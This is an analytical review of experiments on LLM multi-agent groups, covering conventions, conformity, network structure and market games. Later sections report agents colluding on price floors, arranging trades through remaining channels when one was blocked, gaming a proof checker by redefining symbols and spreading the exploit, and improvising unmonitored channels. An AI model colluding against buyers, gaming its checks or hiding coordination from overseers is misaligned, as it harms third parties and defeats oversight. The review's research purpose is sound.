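With every model and word pair, larger groups were more likely to settle on their favoured word. Above some size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size was two agents for Llama and {short, tall}, and about 10,000 for Qwen and {Black, White}. Size can also reverse the preference. Llama agents favoured "straight" when alone, and switched to "gay" only in groups of six or more.

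Chance matters less in a large group for the same reason that a large opinion poll is more accurate. Suppose each agent chooses M with a probability of 52%. In a group of 24, the share choosing M typically varies by about 10 percentage points from one round to the next, so Q will often be ahead. In a group of 10,000, it varies by about half a point, so Q is almost never ahead. A small group can therefore settle on an option that took an early lead by chance, whereas in a large group even a slight pull decides the outcome if it persists.

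Some groups never agreed, such as large groups of Llama agents, which often kept switching between "old" and "young" and between "less" and "more". Flint and colleagues also tried a version in which agents gave brief reasons for their choices. Induction still occurred and grew with group size, but further testing is needed to show whether reversal also occurs in this version.

### The equation for very large groups

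Mean-field analysis treats a group as infinitely large and perfectly mixed, so that chance averages out. Let x_k be the share of agents whose memory is currently k. Flint and colleagues describe how it changes by

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ P_k(i, j).

The first term, −x_k, is the outflow of agents with memory k, since each interaction adds a new entry to their memory. The double sum is the inflow from all combinations of i and j that can lead to k. The product xᵢxⱼ is the probability that a random pair consists of an agent with memory i and one with memory j, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that the first of them then has memory k. An agent whose memory stays the same, because it is already full of M and M comes up again, counts in both terms and cancels out.

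P_k(i, j) depends on how the two agents choose. If an agent with memory i chooses the first word with probability q(i), then when paired with an agent with memory j, it records "I chose the first word, my partner chose the second" with probability q(i)(1 − q(j)). The other three combinations work the same way.

The equation separates dispositions from structure. The dispositions are the 1,365 values of q, and the rules determine the rest. Random pairing gives the product xᵢxⱼ, and the memory limit determines which new memory can follow which old one.

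When agents remember only one interaction, the case is simple enough to work through by hand. Ashery and colleagues give these figures for Llama 3.1 agents in their second interaction.

| Agent's last choice | Partner's last choice | Probability that the agent now chooses M |
|---|---|---|
| M | M | 99.0% |
| Q | M | 95.1% |
| M | Q | 0.5% |
| Q | Q | 0.3% |

If half of all choices are M, the four memories are equally common, and the share of M in the next round is the average of the last column, 48.7%. More generally, if the share is m, the next share is

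0.990m² + (0.951 + 0.005)m(1 − m) + 0.003(1 − m)².

M's share of choices falls each round until it levels off at about 6%. If agents kept responding this way and remembered only one interaction, a large group would settle mostly on Q. Yet all 40 real groups, whose agents remembered five interactions, settled on M. Changing the length of memory could therefore reverse the outcome with the same model.

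With the full memory of five, the resting points are nearly always complete agreement on one of the two words. A resting point is stable if small disturbances die out. For Llama and {straight, gay}, only agreement on "gay" is stable, so a large group that agreed on "straight" would drift away from it. For {her, his}, both conventions are stable in all four models. A large group of GPT-4o agents that began with memories full of "her" would keep using it, although the same agents reach "his" if they begin with empty memories. For Llama and {less, more}, neither convention is stable, which explains why large groups never settled.

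### Is reversal an effect of structure?

Llama's reversal at six agents looks like a clear effect of interaction structure. Adding agents changes which word the group prefers, while the model, prompt and payoffs stay the same. Group size therefore has a causal effect here, by the logic of the two-by-two comparison.

Everything the simulated agents do is already in the stored list of responses, which Flint and colleagues compiled by querying a single model before any agents met. What an agent does after two mismatches is as much a disposition as what it does with an empty memory. The test with an empty memory measures one of 1,365 responses, and calling that one the agent's "individual bias" makes the group's behaviour seem more mysterious than it is.

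Quadir's study predicts group behaviour from single-agent tests and a simulation of the rules. Quadir's claim that "no amount of single-agent evaluation" will reveal such outcomes is therefore true of tests with an empty memory, but not of all single-agent tests. Baumann and Starnini drew a similar conclusion from their results on sharing political posts.

Reversal requires both asymmetric responses from the model and an interaction structure that brings them out. A model that treated the two words symmetrically after every possible memory would show no systematic bias at any group size. If the model is asymmetric, the structure determines which memories occur and how often, and so which asymmetries matter. Knowing the model's responses but not these frequencies can be misleading. After one interaction, Llama 3.1 agents choose Q slightly more often on average, but a forecast based on that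 average would be wrong about all 40 groups.

An investigator can test how much the frequencies matter by giving single agents memories filled by coin toss. If agents that favour "straight" with an empty memory favour "gay" with a random one, filling the memory is enough to reveal the preference, whatever its source. If they still favour "straight", the reversal depends on the particular memories a group generates.

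Every response can be listed only because the game is small. An agent that remembered ten interactions could have about 1.4 million different memories, and the list would be infinite for agents that exchange free text. When a complete list is impractical, the investigator has to run groups of several sizes.

### Separating built-in bias from copying

*Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Nobili, 2026) seems to contradict these results. It concludes that agreement comes mostly from a preference the agents share and hardly at all from their influence on each other. De Nobili placed identical agents on a square grid whose opposite edges join, so that each had four neighbours. The program repeatedly picked an agent at random, told it whether its neighbours' states were "yes" or "no", and asked which state it wanted. The agents had no memory and got no reward for matching.

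To separate the two influences, De Nobili fitted the formula

probability of yes = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(h + Js))),

where s is the number of neighbours at "yes" minus the number at "no". The built-in bias h is the pull towards "yes" when the neighbours are evenly split, and J measures how strongly each neighbour's state matters. His paper writes the same relation in terms of log-odds, as 2(h + Js). The next table uses invented values.

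| Neighbours | h = 1, J = 0.1 | h = 0.1, J = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All four yes | 94% | over 99.9% |
| Two yes, two no | 88% | 55% |
| All four no | 77% | under 0.1% |

Both kinds of agent nearly always answer "yes" when all their neighbours do, so an observer who sees only unanimous "yes" groups can't tell them apart. When all the neighbours say "no", the first kind mostly ignores them, while the second kind copies them.

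De Nobili tested three small models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, and found that h was much larger than J in all of them. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 showed the most measurable copying, with J about 0.35 and h about 2.8 at the lowest temperature. Phi-4-mini had a J close to 0 at every temperature. De Nobili calls the result "consensus by shared preference".

The ratio of h to J, which is 8 for Llama, overstates the imbalance. Four neighbours who agree exert the maximum pull of 4J, or 1.4, and the bias is only twice that. With these values, an agent whose neighbours all say "no" still answers "yes" 94% of the time.

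De Nobili also argues that a user learns no more from agreement among such agents than from repeated answers by one agent. This is right if the agents all share the same bias. His further claim that agreement does count as evidence when copying is strong relative to bias doesn't follow, because copying can spread one agent's mistake through the whole group. Agreement is good evidence only if the agents had some independent grounds for their answers.

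The conflict with the naming game is smaller than it looks, because De Nobili's models are smaller, his agents get no points for matching, and they choose between "yes" and "no", where LLMs tend to strongly prefer one of the words. He reports that changes to the prompt can greatly alter the balance between h and J. His values therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model, and an investigator has to measure them again for each prompt and choice of words.

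### A thousand agents and two meaningless options

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia removed the bias as far as they could to study copying alone in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), a version of which appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026. Each agent supports one of two options labelled with arbitrary letters, such as k and z, with the agents split evenly at the start. The program picks an agent at random, shows it a list of all the others and the letters they support, and asks which it wants to support. The agent gets no reward and no instruction to agree. The letters also swap roles at random, which cancels out any slight preference for one of them. When De Marzo and colleagues tried "yes" and "no" instead, the preference for "yes" was too strong for swapping to remove.

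If m is the share supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second, an agent chooses the first with a probability of approximately

½[1 + tanh(βm)].

This is De Nobili's curve with h = 0 and βm in place of Js. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. With a 60–40 split, an agent joins the majority 55% of the time when β is 0.5, 69% when it is 2, and 82% when it is 3.75.

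When β is below 1, a small majority tends to shrink, and the group stays divided. When β is above 1, a majority grows, but the group may still not become unanimous. In a large group that already agrees, an agent picks the other option with a probability of about exp(−2β). Unanimity is likely only if the group has fewer than about one such dissenter at a time, which requires

β > ½ ln N.

For 50 agents, β has to exceed about 2.0, and for 1,000 about 3.5.

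In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. For most models, β fell as groups grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that unanimity becomes practically unreachable above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the level required for unanimity at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. The time GPT-4 Turbo takes to agree at that size was measured in a single simulation.

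De Marzo and colleagues compare these numbers with informal human groups, which reach 150 to 300 people. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, advises caution about this comparison because people coordinate through relationships, language and institutions, while these agents only saw a list of choices.

The models that failed to agree could still identify which option was more common. When De Marzo and colleagues asked for the more frequent letter in nearly balanced lists of 501 letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 75%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, identified the majority at least as well as GPT-4 Turbo but was less inclined to join it, which is a difference in disposition.

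In De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, larger groups are less likely to agree, whereas in the naming game they usually agree and the outcome becomes more certain. The results differ because an agent in the naming game sees its own last five interactions whether the group has ten members or a million, while in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment each additional agent lengthens the list that every agent sees. Most models respond less strongly to the same majority when the list is long. An investigator who increases group size should therefore check whether the agents' prompts change as well.

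### When copying overrides a preference

In *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, Dolan (2026) describes a follow-up preprint by De Marzo and others that covers nine models and 100 pairs of opinions on subjects such as environmental policy. Each agent's behaviour reflected both its own bias and its tendency to follow the majority. Groups of 50 often agreed for a long time on a position that their members opposed individually, because an early majority had formed by chance.

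The invented agents with h = 0.1 and J = 1 show how this can happen. They slightly prefer "yes", but if all of them start at "no", each has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing its answer on its turn, so the group can stay at "no" for a long time.

This differs from the reversal in large Llama groups, although both leave a group with a choice its members initially disfavour. If the experimenter repeats the run from the same starting point, an accident of the early rounds should produce different outcomes, while a reversal caused by the agents' responses to memory should produce the same outcome nearly every time once the group is large enough. A better start may prevent the accident, but a large group of Llama agents would drift to "gay" even if it began in full agreement on "straight".

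However, correcting how a group starts may not help once it has settled. In the follow-up study, a small number of agents that always supported one position could bring the whole group to that position, and the group kept it after the experimenters removed those agents. An investigator who arrived then would find only ordinary agents, whose individual preferences would not explain the group's position.

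## Keeping the agents and changing who can see and talk to whom

An investigator can change a group's interaction structure by adding agents, or by keeping the number fixed and changing only who observes whom or who can message whom. In the second case, every agent runs on the same model and has the same prompt, apart from the lines that report what it has seen. If outcomes differ more between two arrangements than between repeated runs of the same one, the arrangement caused the difference, at least for that model and prompt.

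Adding links can complicate the comparison because, as with larger groups, it can lengthen the prompt, which may itself change how a model responds. Another complication is that links may carry a record of actions, a record of earnings, or a message, and in some games they also determine who benefits from whose choices. The experimenter has to set the links, because agents that choose their own may sort themselves by disposition.

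### When more observation helps and when it harms

*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) applied this design to six games. Ten copies of Qwen 2.5, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, played 20 rounds. By default, an agent saw only its own history and an anonymous summary of the last round. After round 1, the experimenters added one-way links at random. Each link showed one agent the past actions of another, but not its payoffs. The number of links ranged from 0 to 90, enough for every agent to observe every other agent. Each setting had 12 runs.

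In the table, welfare is the group's total payoff, with each round counting 5% less than the one before. In the guessing game, welfare is the negative of the distance from the target, so values closer to zero are better.

| Game | The agent's choice | Welfare, no links | Welfare, 90 links | Rank correlation of welfare with links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Take a safe reward or pay to try an unknown one | 1,823 | 2,031 | +0.89 |
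| Sum guessing | Pick a number so that the group's sum hits a hidden target | −8,640 | −5,665 | +0.35 |
| Stag hunt | Join a hunt that succeeds only if all ten join | 2,082 | 2,408 | +0.06 |
| Public goods | Give tokens to a common pool or keep them | 9,299 | 5,514 | −0.60 |
| Threshold public goods | The same, but the pool pays only after reaching a threshold | 3,628 | 2,793 | −0.24 |
| El Farol | Go to a bar that is pleasant only if at most six go | 192 | 125 | −0.54 |

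More observation helped in the first two games and made no clear difference in the stag hunt, where the agents mostly coordinated anyway. It did harm in the last three games, where behaviour that benefits one agent hurts the group. Ilami and Heydari conclude that observation spreads whatever behaviour is attractive to individual agents, so its value depends on whether that behaviour also serves the group.

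They call this a regularity in one model and not a law, which is appropriately cautious given that there are only six games. If the signs had nothing to do with the type of game, three positive and three negative values would still fall into this order one time in 20.

Welfare can also rise and fall between the two extremes, so comparing only two settings can mislead. In the threshold game, welfare fell from 3,628 at 0 links to 3,057 at 40, recovered to 3,572 at 70, and then dropped to 2,793. Comparing only 0 links with 70 would have shown almost no effect. In El Farol, the agents did badly at every setting. Perfect coordination would have earned about 821, and ten agents who always stayed at home would have earned 128, slightly more than the agents who could see everyone.

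### A free-riding game worked through

In the public-goods game, each agent gets 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put in the pool. The program multiplies the pool by 5 and divides it equally among the ten agents. Each token an agent contributes therefore gives that agent 0.5 tokens back and gives the other nine a total of 4.5.

| | First agent's payoff | Payoff of each other agent | Group total |
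|---|---|---|---|
| All ten give 20 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| The first keeps its 20, the others give 20 | 110 | 90 | 920 |
| All ten keep their 20 | 20 | 20 | 200 |

When an agent keeps its tokens, it gains 10 and the group loses 80. The welfare figures imply that agents without links gave about 13 tokens on average and agents that saw everyone gave about 6. These averages weight early rounds slightly more than late ones.

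Links don't change these payoffs, so their effect must come from how the agents use the information. Ilami and Heydari found that agents followed those they observed. When the observed agents had given one token more on average, an agent gave 0.38 tokens more on its next move, other things being equal.

Suppose, as a simplification, that every agent moves 38% of the way towards the average of the others each round. Nine agents give 20 tokens and the tenth gives nothing. Each of the nine sees an average of 17.8 and gives 0.84 less in the next round, a total drop of 7.6. The tenth sees an average of 20 and gives 7.6 more, so the pool stays at 180.

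So copying does not reduce contributions by itself, but it does if low contributors are harder to influence than high ones. If the tenth agent never gives anything, because keeping its tokens earns it more, the other nine reduce their contributions by about 4% a round and give fewer than 9 tokens each by round 20. The decline in the experiment therefore requires both the links and a disposition to match others' lower contributions more readily than their higher ones. Ilami and Heydari's test establishes that the agents copy each other but doesn't compare increases with decreases, although their logs would allow it.

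### The same number of links in different patterns

Ilami and Heydari also kept the number of links at 40 and changed how the links were arranged. In the hub network a few agents have many links, while in the regular network all have the same number. The barbell has two densely linked clusters joined by a bridge. The expander spreads its links so that behaviour can cross the group quickly. The spectral gap measures how fast behaviour mixes through a network, and a low value indicates a bottleneck.

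| Pattern | Spectral gap | Public goods | Threshold public goods | El Farol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.34 | 8,870 | 3,567 | 163 |
| Expander | 0.40 | 8,032 | 3,425 | 151 |
| Regular | 0.44 | 8,761 | 3,135 | 124 |
| Barbell | 0.07 | 6,189 | 3,110 | 110 |

The pattern made no clear difference in the guessing game or the stag hunt, and changed welfare by less than 2% in the bandit game. In the three games in the table, the barbell came last, 13% to 33% below the best pattern. Ilami and Heydari suggest that each cluster settles into its own bad habit because it gets little information from the other.

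This explanation fits the public-goods game better than the other two. In that game, the regular network did about as badly as the barbell, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. But the regular network mixes fastest of the four, so a bottleneck can't explain its poor result.

### What the protocol fixes and what the agents do

Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) make a much broader claim in *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*. They argue that agents' collective behaviour is limited by how they connect, not by their individual ability. They start from Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents that opened in January 2026, where 93.5% of posts receive no reply.

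They measure equality of participation with a score for each discussion thread. Let k be the number of members, dᵢ the number of threads that member i belongs to across the platform, and d̄ the average of these numbers within the thread. The score is

1 − Σ |dᵢ − dⱼ| / (k² d̄),

where the sum runs over all pairs of members. It is 1 if all members are equally active and falls towards 1/k, or 0.2 in a thread of five, if one hub is far more active than the rest. Moltbook's average is 0.41, compared with 0.52 for Reddit and 0.69 for face-to-face contacts at a conference. Lu and colleagues concede that these figures can't separate the effect of the agents from that of the platform, because the human data differ from Moltbook in both.

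To show that the problem doesn't depend on the model, they ran discussions with 22 LLMs. The agents debated a proposed norm of stating one's confidence as a percentage and numbering one's points. They met in groups of two, three or five, or in groups of five that always included the same hub. Within each round of experiments, the participation score for a given arrangement was practically identical across models.

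It could hardly have been otherwise, because the experimenters assigned the agents to threads. With 100 agents, the hub sits in all 25 threads of a round and everyone else sits in one. The members of a full thread therefore have counts of 25, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The differences add up to 96, the average is 5.8, and the score is 1 − 96/(25 × 5.8) = 0.34. Lu and colleagues report 0.339. Anyone can calculate this number without running a model. (The formula printed in their paper has k(k − 1) in place of k², which would give 0.17, but their results for the larger groups match the version above.)

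The score is defined only for threads of three or more, so the reported score of exactly 0 for pairs is a convention. Lu and colleagues mark the score as not applicable for a set of company emails that contains only pairs.

The agents' behaviour, by contrast, varied widely under identical conditions, with the share that ended up supporting the norm ranging from about 0 with GLM-5 to about 1 with GPT-5.4. Lu and colleagues take this to mean that topology determines which outcomes are possible and the model determines which one occurs. But a structure that allows anything from no adoption to full adoption does little to constrain the outcome.

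Their causal evidence comes from 1,040 simulations of 100 programmed agents, none of which uses an LLM. In the pair conditions, an agent that meets an adopter of the norm has a 5% chance of adopting it. In groups of three or five, an agent always adopts the norm if all the other members have, and has a 30% chance of adopting it if only a majority have. When 5% of agents started as adopters, the norm reached 91% of agents in pairs, 1.6% in threes and 0.3% in fives. When 15% started as adopters, it reached 97% in threes.

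Lu and colleagues write that they changed only the topology, but they also changed the adoption rule. Agents in pairs adopted the norm with a probability of 5% after meeting an adopter, whereas under the group rule they would always adopt it. Running the pairs with the group rule would separate the effect of topology from the effect of the adoption rule. The description also seems incomplete, because adoption in groups of three fell below its starting level even though agents have no way to drop the norm under the stated rules.

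The results are also an odd basis for the paper's advice to replace broadcasting with group discussion. The norm spread through pairs from a very small start, but groups blocked it until about a tenth of the agents had adopted it. The simulations do show that requiring several simultaneous adopters creates a tipping point, whatever kind of agent follows the rule.

### Conformity in hub-based and distributed groups

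Experimenters' code can also create a network effect in groups of LLM agents. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, had groups of seven agents judge 448 claims that editors at the fact-checking site Snopes had rated true or false. In most conditions, a formula computed each agent's new verdict by adding up the stated confidence on each side, with weights, and choosing the side with the higher total. The setting that usually worked best gave an agent's own confidence a weight of 0.75 and each neighbour's a weight of 0.25.

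If all the agents are equally confident, an agent whose two neighbours both disagree with it keeps its verdict, because its own verdict has a weight of 0.75 and theirs total 0.50. With six disagreeing neighbours, the total is 1.50 and the agent switches. The formula therefore makes agents in dense networks switch more easily, whichever model they run on.

The condition without the formula is more informative, because there the model itself decides after reading its neighbours' reports.

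| Model | Accuracy alone | Ring, two neighbours | Complete graph | Rounds to agreement, ring | Rounds to agreement, complete graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 64% | 69% | 74% | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 71% | 76% | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | 67% | 70% | 75% | 6.7 | 5.1 |

With all three models, the denser network agreed sooner and was right more often. Accuracy rose by only 5 percentage points, and Han, Tan and colleagues report standard errors of up to 9 points, so the consistent improvement is better evidence than any one model's result. A star network, in which six agents report to a hub that decides, did about as well as the ring.

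Faster agreement had a drawback, because in the runs with the formula, denser networks of GPT-4o agents produced more wrong verdicts held with high confidence. Hub-based groups depended heavily on the hub, so the structure determined which agent's disposition had the most influence. When half the agents under the hub ran on GPT-4o and half on GPT-3.5, the group's verdict was right 82% of the time with GPT-4o as the hub and 77% with GPT-3.5.

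Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a much larger effect from changing who knew what. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all shared favoured the worse option, and the facts that showed the other was better were split among them. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly 100% of the time. With most models, groups chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of cases, below the 50% expected by chance, but groups of Mythos 5 agents did so in about 85%. Splitting up the facts therefore lowered accuracy by more than 60 percentage points for most models and by only about 15 for Mythos 5.

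### Fixed neighbours and cooperation

In a prisoner's dilemma, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better individually by defecting. Experiments with people suggest that keeping the same neighbours can help players cooperate. Han, Battu and colleagues (2024) repeated one such experiment with LLMs in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*. A player who cooperates pays a cost c for each of its k neighbours, and each neighbour receives a benefit b. In the human study, cooperation on a fixed ring became established when b/c exceeded k.

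The case of two neighbours shows where this threshold can come from. Let c be 10 points and b be 60, and suppose a block of cooperators sits next to a block of defectors. A cooperator inside its block earns 2 × 60 − 2 × 10 = 100, and one at the edge earns 60 − 20 = 40. The defector next to the edge earns 60. If the cooperator at the edge copies its more successful neighbour, it keeps cooperating. With b at 20, the inner cooperator and the defector both earn 20, so the inner cooperator no longer has an advantage. Cooperators can't stay together like this when partners change every round.

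LLM agents did not follow the human pattern. GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time whatever the benefit or the number of neighbours, and often alternated between cooperating and defecting. GPT-4 cooperated more with changing partners than with fixed ones, the opposite of what people do.

The "cannot" in the title overstates the result, however, because GPT-4 reached high cooperation on the sparsest rings when the benefit was large. In a separate test, the experimenters gradually replaced an agent's four cooperating neighbours with defectors, and GPT-4 and Claude had almost stopped cooperating by the time three of the four defected. These models reacted to their neighbours, but this didn't produce stable cooperation in the group. The averages come from only five repetitions, and the prompt told the models to pretend to be human, which may have affected how they played.

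Ilami and Heydari's later barbell result, which they describe as a reversal of the human pattern, seems to confirm that clusters don't protect cooperation among LLM agents, but their game removes both conditions that make clusters useful. All contributions go into one pool, so cooperators in a cluster can't direct benefits to each other. Agents also never see payoffs through their links, so they can't copy a more successful neighbour. A fairer test would repeat the ring experiment with newer models, local benefits and visible earnings.

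### Messages and price boards in a market

In markets, information that helps sellers coordinate can harm buyers. Anthropic ran a pricing game with three to eight agents as sellers, who all had the same wholesale cost and each aimed to maximise their own profit. When the sellers had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on price floors by round 3. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny.

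The agreements are direct evidence of explicit collusion, but the matched prices are harder to interpret because competing sellers of identical goods would also end up at the same price, their wholesale cost. Matching is a sign of collusion only if the shared price is well above that cost, and Anthropic's account gives neither the prices nor a competitive baseline. It also doesn't name the model, give the number of runs for this game, or report whether eight sellers colluded as readily as three. In the textbook model, the discount factor needed for collusion rises from 0.67 with three sellers to 0.875 with eight.

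Even if the matched prices were high, the experiment would not show that agents can collude without any channel, because every seller could watch the others through the board. Separating the effect of talk from the effect of observation requires four arrangements: messages and a board, a board alone, messages alone, and neither. Anthropic reports on a market with messages and one with only the board.

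In one missing arrangement, sellers would have messages but no board, so they could agree on a price floor but couldn't directly check whether the others kept to it. If the floor held anyway, agreement would matter more than monitoring. In another, sellers would have neither messages nor a board, but each would still know its own sales. In a market for identical goods, a seller that suddenly sells nothing can infer that someone has undercut it, which could still trigger a price war.

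### Closing one channel in an auction

Agents may also use whatever channel remains. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a forum post, describes auctions with three buyers and three sellers over eight rounds. When a bid matched an offer, the trade took place at their midpoint. The agents had to maximise profit and could send messages, but the prompt didn't suggest what to write. Sellers running on models from several developers proposed minimum prices and took turns winning trades.

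Another LLM, o3, read the logs and rated the agents' conduct for illegality from 0 to 10. The share of games rated at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. If the ratings are reliable, this range suggests differences between the models, since the rules and the channel were the same throughout.

In some games, the experimenter blocked messages between agents of the same role, and the post describes sellers who then made arrangements with buyers. One seller running on DeepSeek R1 told a buyer to bid 50 against its own offer of 14, so that they would trade at 32 and undercut the others. The rating model gave this 10 out of 10. The pair may have gained an unfair advantage over the other traders, but undercutting rival sellers is the opposite of what a price cartel requires.

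The post also does not compare prices in markets with and without messages, so the effect of the channel on buyers is unknown. For the games with blocked messages, it gives selected cases but no rates. Those cases show that agents still tried to arrange trades in advance when the channel between sellers was closed, so an investigator who removes one channel should read what the agents send through the others.

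### Open channels that spread cheating and exposed it

Google DeepMind's *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, published in September 2026, describes a group of agents that had several ways to communicate. According to Kumari's *Can AI agents police each other?* (2026), 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 math problems and submitted proofs to an automatic checker. They had a public board, private messages, a form for reporting problems, and a shared library of accepted proofs. Their instructions forbade cheating.

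One agent found that redefining mathematical symbols inside its submission turned a hard problem into a trivial one, and the checker accepted the proof. Accepted proofs went into the library automatically, where other agents could read the trick, and some passed it on in messages. TecnoAndroid's *Google DeepMind, 100 agenti AI e un exploit diffuso in 27 minuti* reports that the exploit spread within 27 minutes and that the swarm "solved" the 34 remaining problems. Nine agents used the exploit on their own initiative and persuaded five more to use it. Another 24 refused and tried to raise the alarm, and 62 never noticed.

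Of the 38 agents that knew about the exploit, 14 cheated and 24 objected. All 38 ran on the same model, so a single label such as "honest" or "dishonest" would not describe that model. The split may have been partly due to what each agent had read, which problems it was working on, and chance variation in the model's answers.

The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* reports the researchers' conclusion that developers should give agents attractive, monitored channels, because agents without legitimate channels will improvise hidden ones. The agents in the Hugging Face incident did set up their own message boards. Anthropic describes a different problem, in which agents that shared a job queue and had no other way to coordinate flooded it with requests. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

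These cases make the advice plausible but don't test it, because the swarm and the Hugging Face agents differed in model, task and environment as well as in their channels. A direct test would run the same Gemini agents on the same problems and change one channel at a time. The library is the obvious channel to change first, because the exploit spread through it without any agent choosing to share it. If new proofs entered the library only after a more thorough check, the cheating might spread more slowly, but the agents that inspected suspicious proofs would also have fewer to inspect.

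## Keeping the rules and changing the agents

In the reverse design, the experimenter keeps the market or task the same and changes the agents' model, prompt or goal. Changing every agent in the same way tests the effect of a disposition, while changing only some of them also changes the composition of the group.

A result from a mixed group therefore needs to be compared with results from uniform groups of each kind. Suppose a pair of kind A sellers raises prices 20% above the competitive level and a pair of kind B sellers doesn't raise them at all. If a mixed pair raises prices 10%, halfway between the two, mixing has had no effect of its own. A rise of 3% or 17% would mean that the two kinds affect each other in a way that the uniform pairs don't reveal.

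### Small changes to a seller's prompt

Fish and colleagues put pairs of GPT-4 sellers in the logit duopoly for 300 rounds. They prompted each seller to maximise its long-run profit and didn't mention coordination. Each round, the seller received a record of recent rounds and the short notes it had written for itself. The sellers couldn't send messages, yet their prices and profits soon rose above the competitive level. *How language model agents reshape price competition* later reproduced this kind of set-up and found prices close to the monopoly level.

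Fish and colleagues compared two wordings of the prompt. In one, they told the seller not to do anything that would undermine profitability, and in the other, they reminded it that it would usually sell more by pricing below a competitor. Prices were above the competitive level with both, but higher with the first. Neither wording is an instruction to collude, and a firm could choose either without thinking about its rivals.

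The sellers' notes suggested that fear of a price war was one reason for the high prices. Notes alone are weak evidence, because a model's stated reasons may not have produced its choice. Fish and colleagues therefore also planted price-war reasoning in some agents, and concluded that it contributes to high prices.

The link may not hold across models. Lee counted how often sellers mentioned a price war in their notes. DeepSeek sellers did so in 53% of cases and Claude sellers in 4%, but markets of four Claude sellers had a mean profit-gain index of 0.79, against 0.24 for DeepSeek. The comparison doesn't refute Fish and colleagues, since sellers may write about price wars because they are in one. But an investigator can't rank models' tendency to collude by how often they mention price wars.

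### How patient a seller has to be

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* varies the agents more widely and starts from a model of two sellers that use a grim-trigger strategy, which answers any undercutting with a permanent return to competitive prices, as in the earlier textbook calculation. Let π_c be a seller's profit per round while both collude, π_d its profit in the round when it undercuts, and π_n its profit under competition. Colluding pays if

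π_c/(1 − δ) ≥ π_d + δπ_n/(1 − δ),

which gives

δ ≥ (π_d − π_c) / (π_d − π_n).

In the logit duopoly, π_c is 0.3375 at the monopoly price and π_n is 0.2230. Sellers in the model have only two prices, so a seller can undercut only by dropping to the competitive price, which earns it 0.3680. The threshold is then 0.0305/0.1450, or 0.21. A seller that could choose any price would cut only to 1.66 and earn 0.4117, which raises the threshold to 0.39. If the collusive price is 1.80 and sellers can choose any price, the threshold is 0.26, because there is less to gain by undercutting a lower price.

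The threshold rises if a rival may fail to notice the cut. With a probability ρ of noticing, it becomes

(π_d − π_c) / (π_d − π_c + ρ(π_c − π_n)).

When the sellers charge the monopoly price and either can choose how far to undercut it, a ρ of 0.1 raises the threshold from 0.39 to 0.87. Each seller's temptation to cheat depends on how well the other can see its prices. If only one seller has price data, that seller has more reason to cheat, because its rival can't see its prices.

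### Ten markets, one set of rules for demand

The experimenters ran each market ten times for up to 1,000 rounds. Their LLM sellers used a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters and usually saw the last 100 rounds. The prompts gave patient sellers a δ of 0.95 and impatient sellers a δ of 0. The experimenters counted a market as settled once all prices had stayed within 5% of the lowest for 100 rounds.

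| Sellers | What the experimenters varied | Rise over the two-seller competitive price | Rounds until settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | Reference case | 22% | 195 |
| Two impatient | Disposition | About 0% | 159 |
| One patient, one impatient | Composition | 10% | 141 |
| Two patient, one without rival's prices | Structure | 7% | 151 |
| LLM and adaptive Q-learner | Composition | 8% | Never |
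| LLM and frozen Q-learner | Composition | 2% | Never |
| LLMs with 32 and 14 billion parameters | Composition | 21% | 458 |
| Three patient | Structure | 36% | 208 |
| Four patient | Structure | 11% | 542 |
| Five patient | Structure | 3% | Never |

The last three percentages are the published ones. They become 46%, 23% and 15% when measured against each market's own competitive price, as calculated earlier. The settling rule gets stricter as sellers are added, because the number of pairs of prices that must stay close together rises from one with two sellers to ten with five. Some of the extra delay may therefore come from the rule.

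### What the mixed pairs show

The pair of patient sellers reached 22% and the pair of impatient sellers 0%, so the mixed pair's 10% is almost exactly halfway. Replacing a patient seller with an impatient one lowered prices. The experimenters conclude that differences in patience themselves disrupt collusion, but there is no sign that the difference between the sellers lowered prices any further.

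The theory also predicts no collusion in this pair, since a δ of 0 is below every threshold. No threat of punishment is needed to explain the remaining 10%. In a typical run, the patient seller charged 1.65 and the impatient one 1.60. The most profitable immediate reply to 1.65 is 1.55, so even a seller that cares only about the current round will price above the competitive 1.47 if its rival stays high. Prices of 1.65 and 1.55 average 9% above the competitive price, and the patient seller still earns more than it would under competition.

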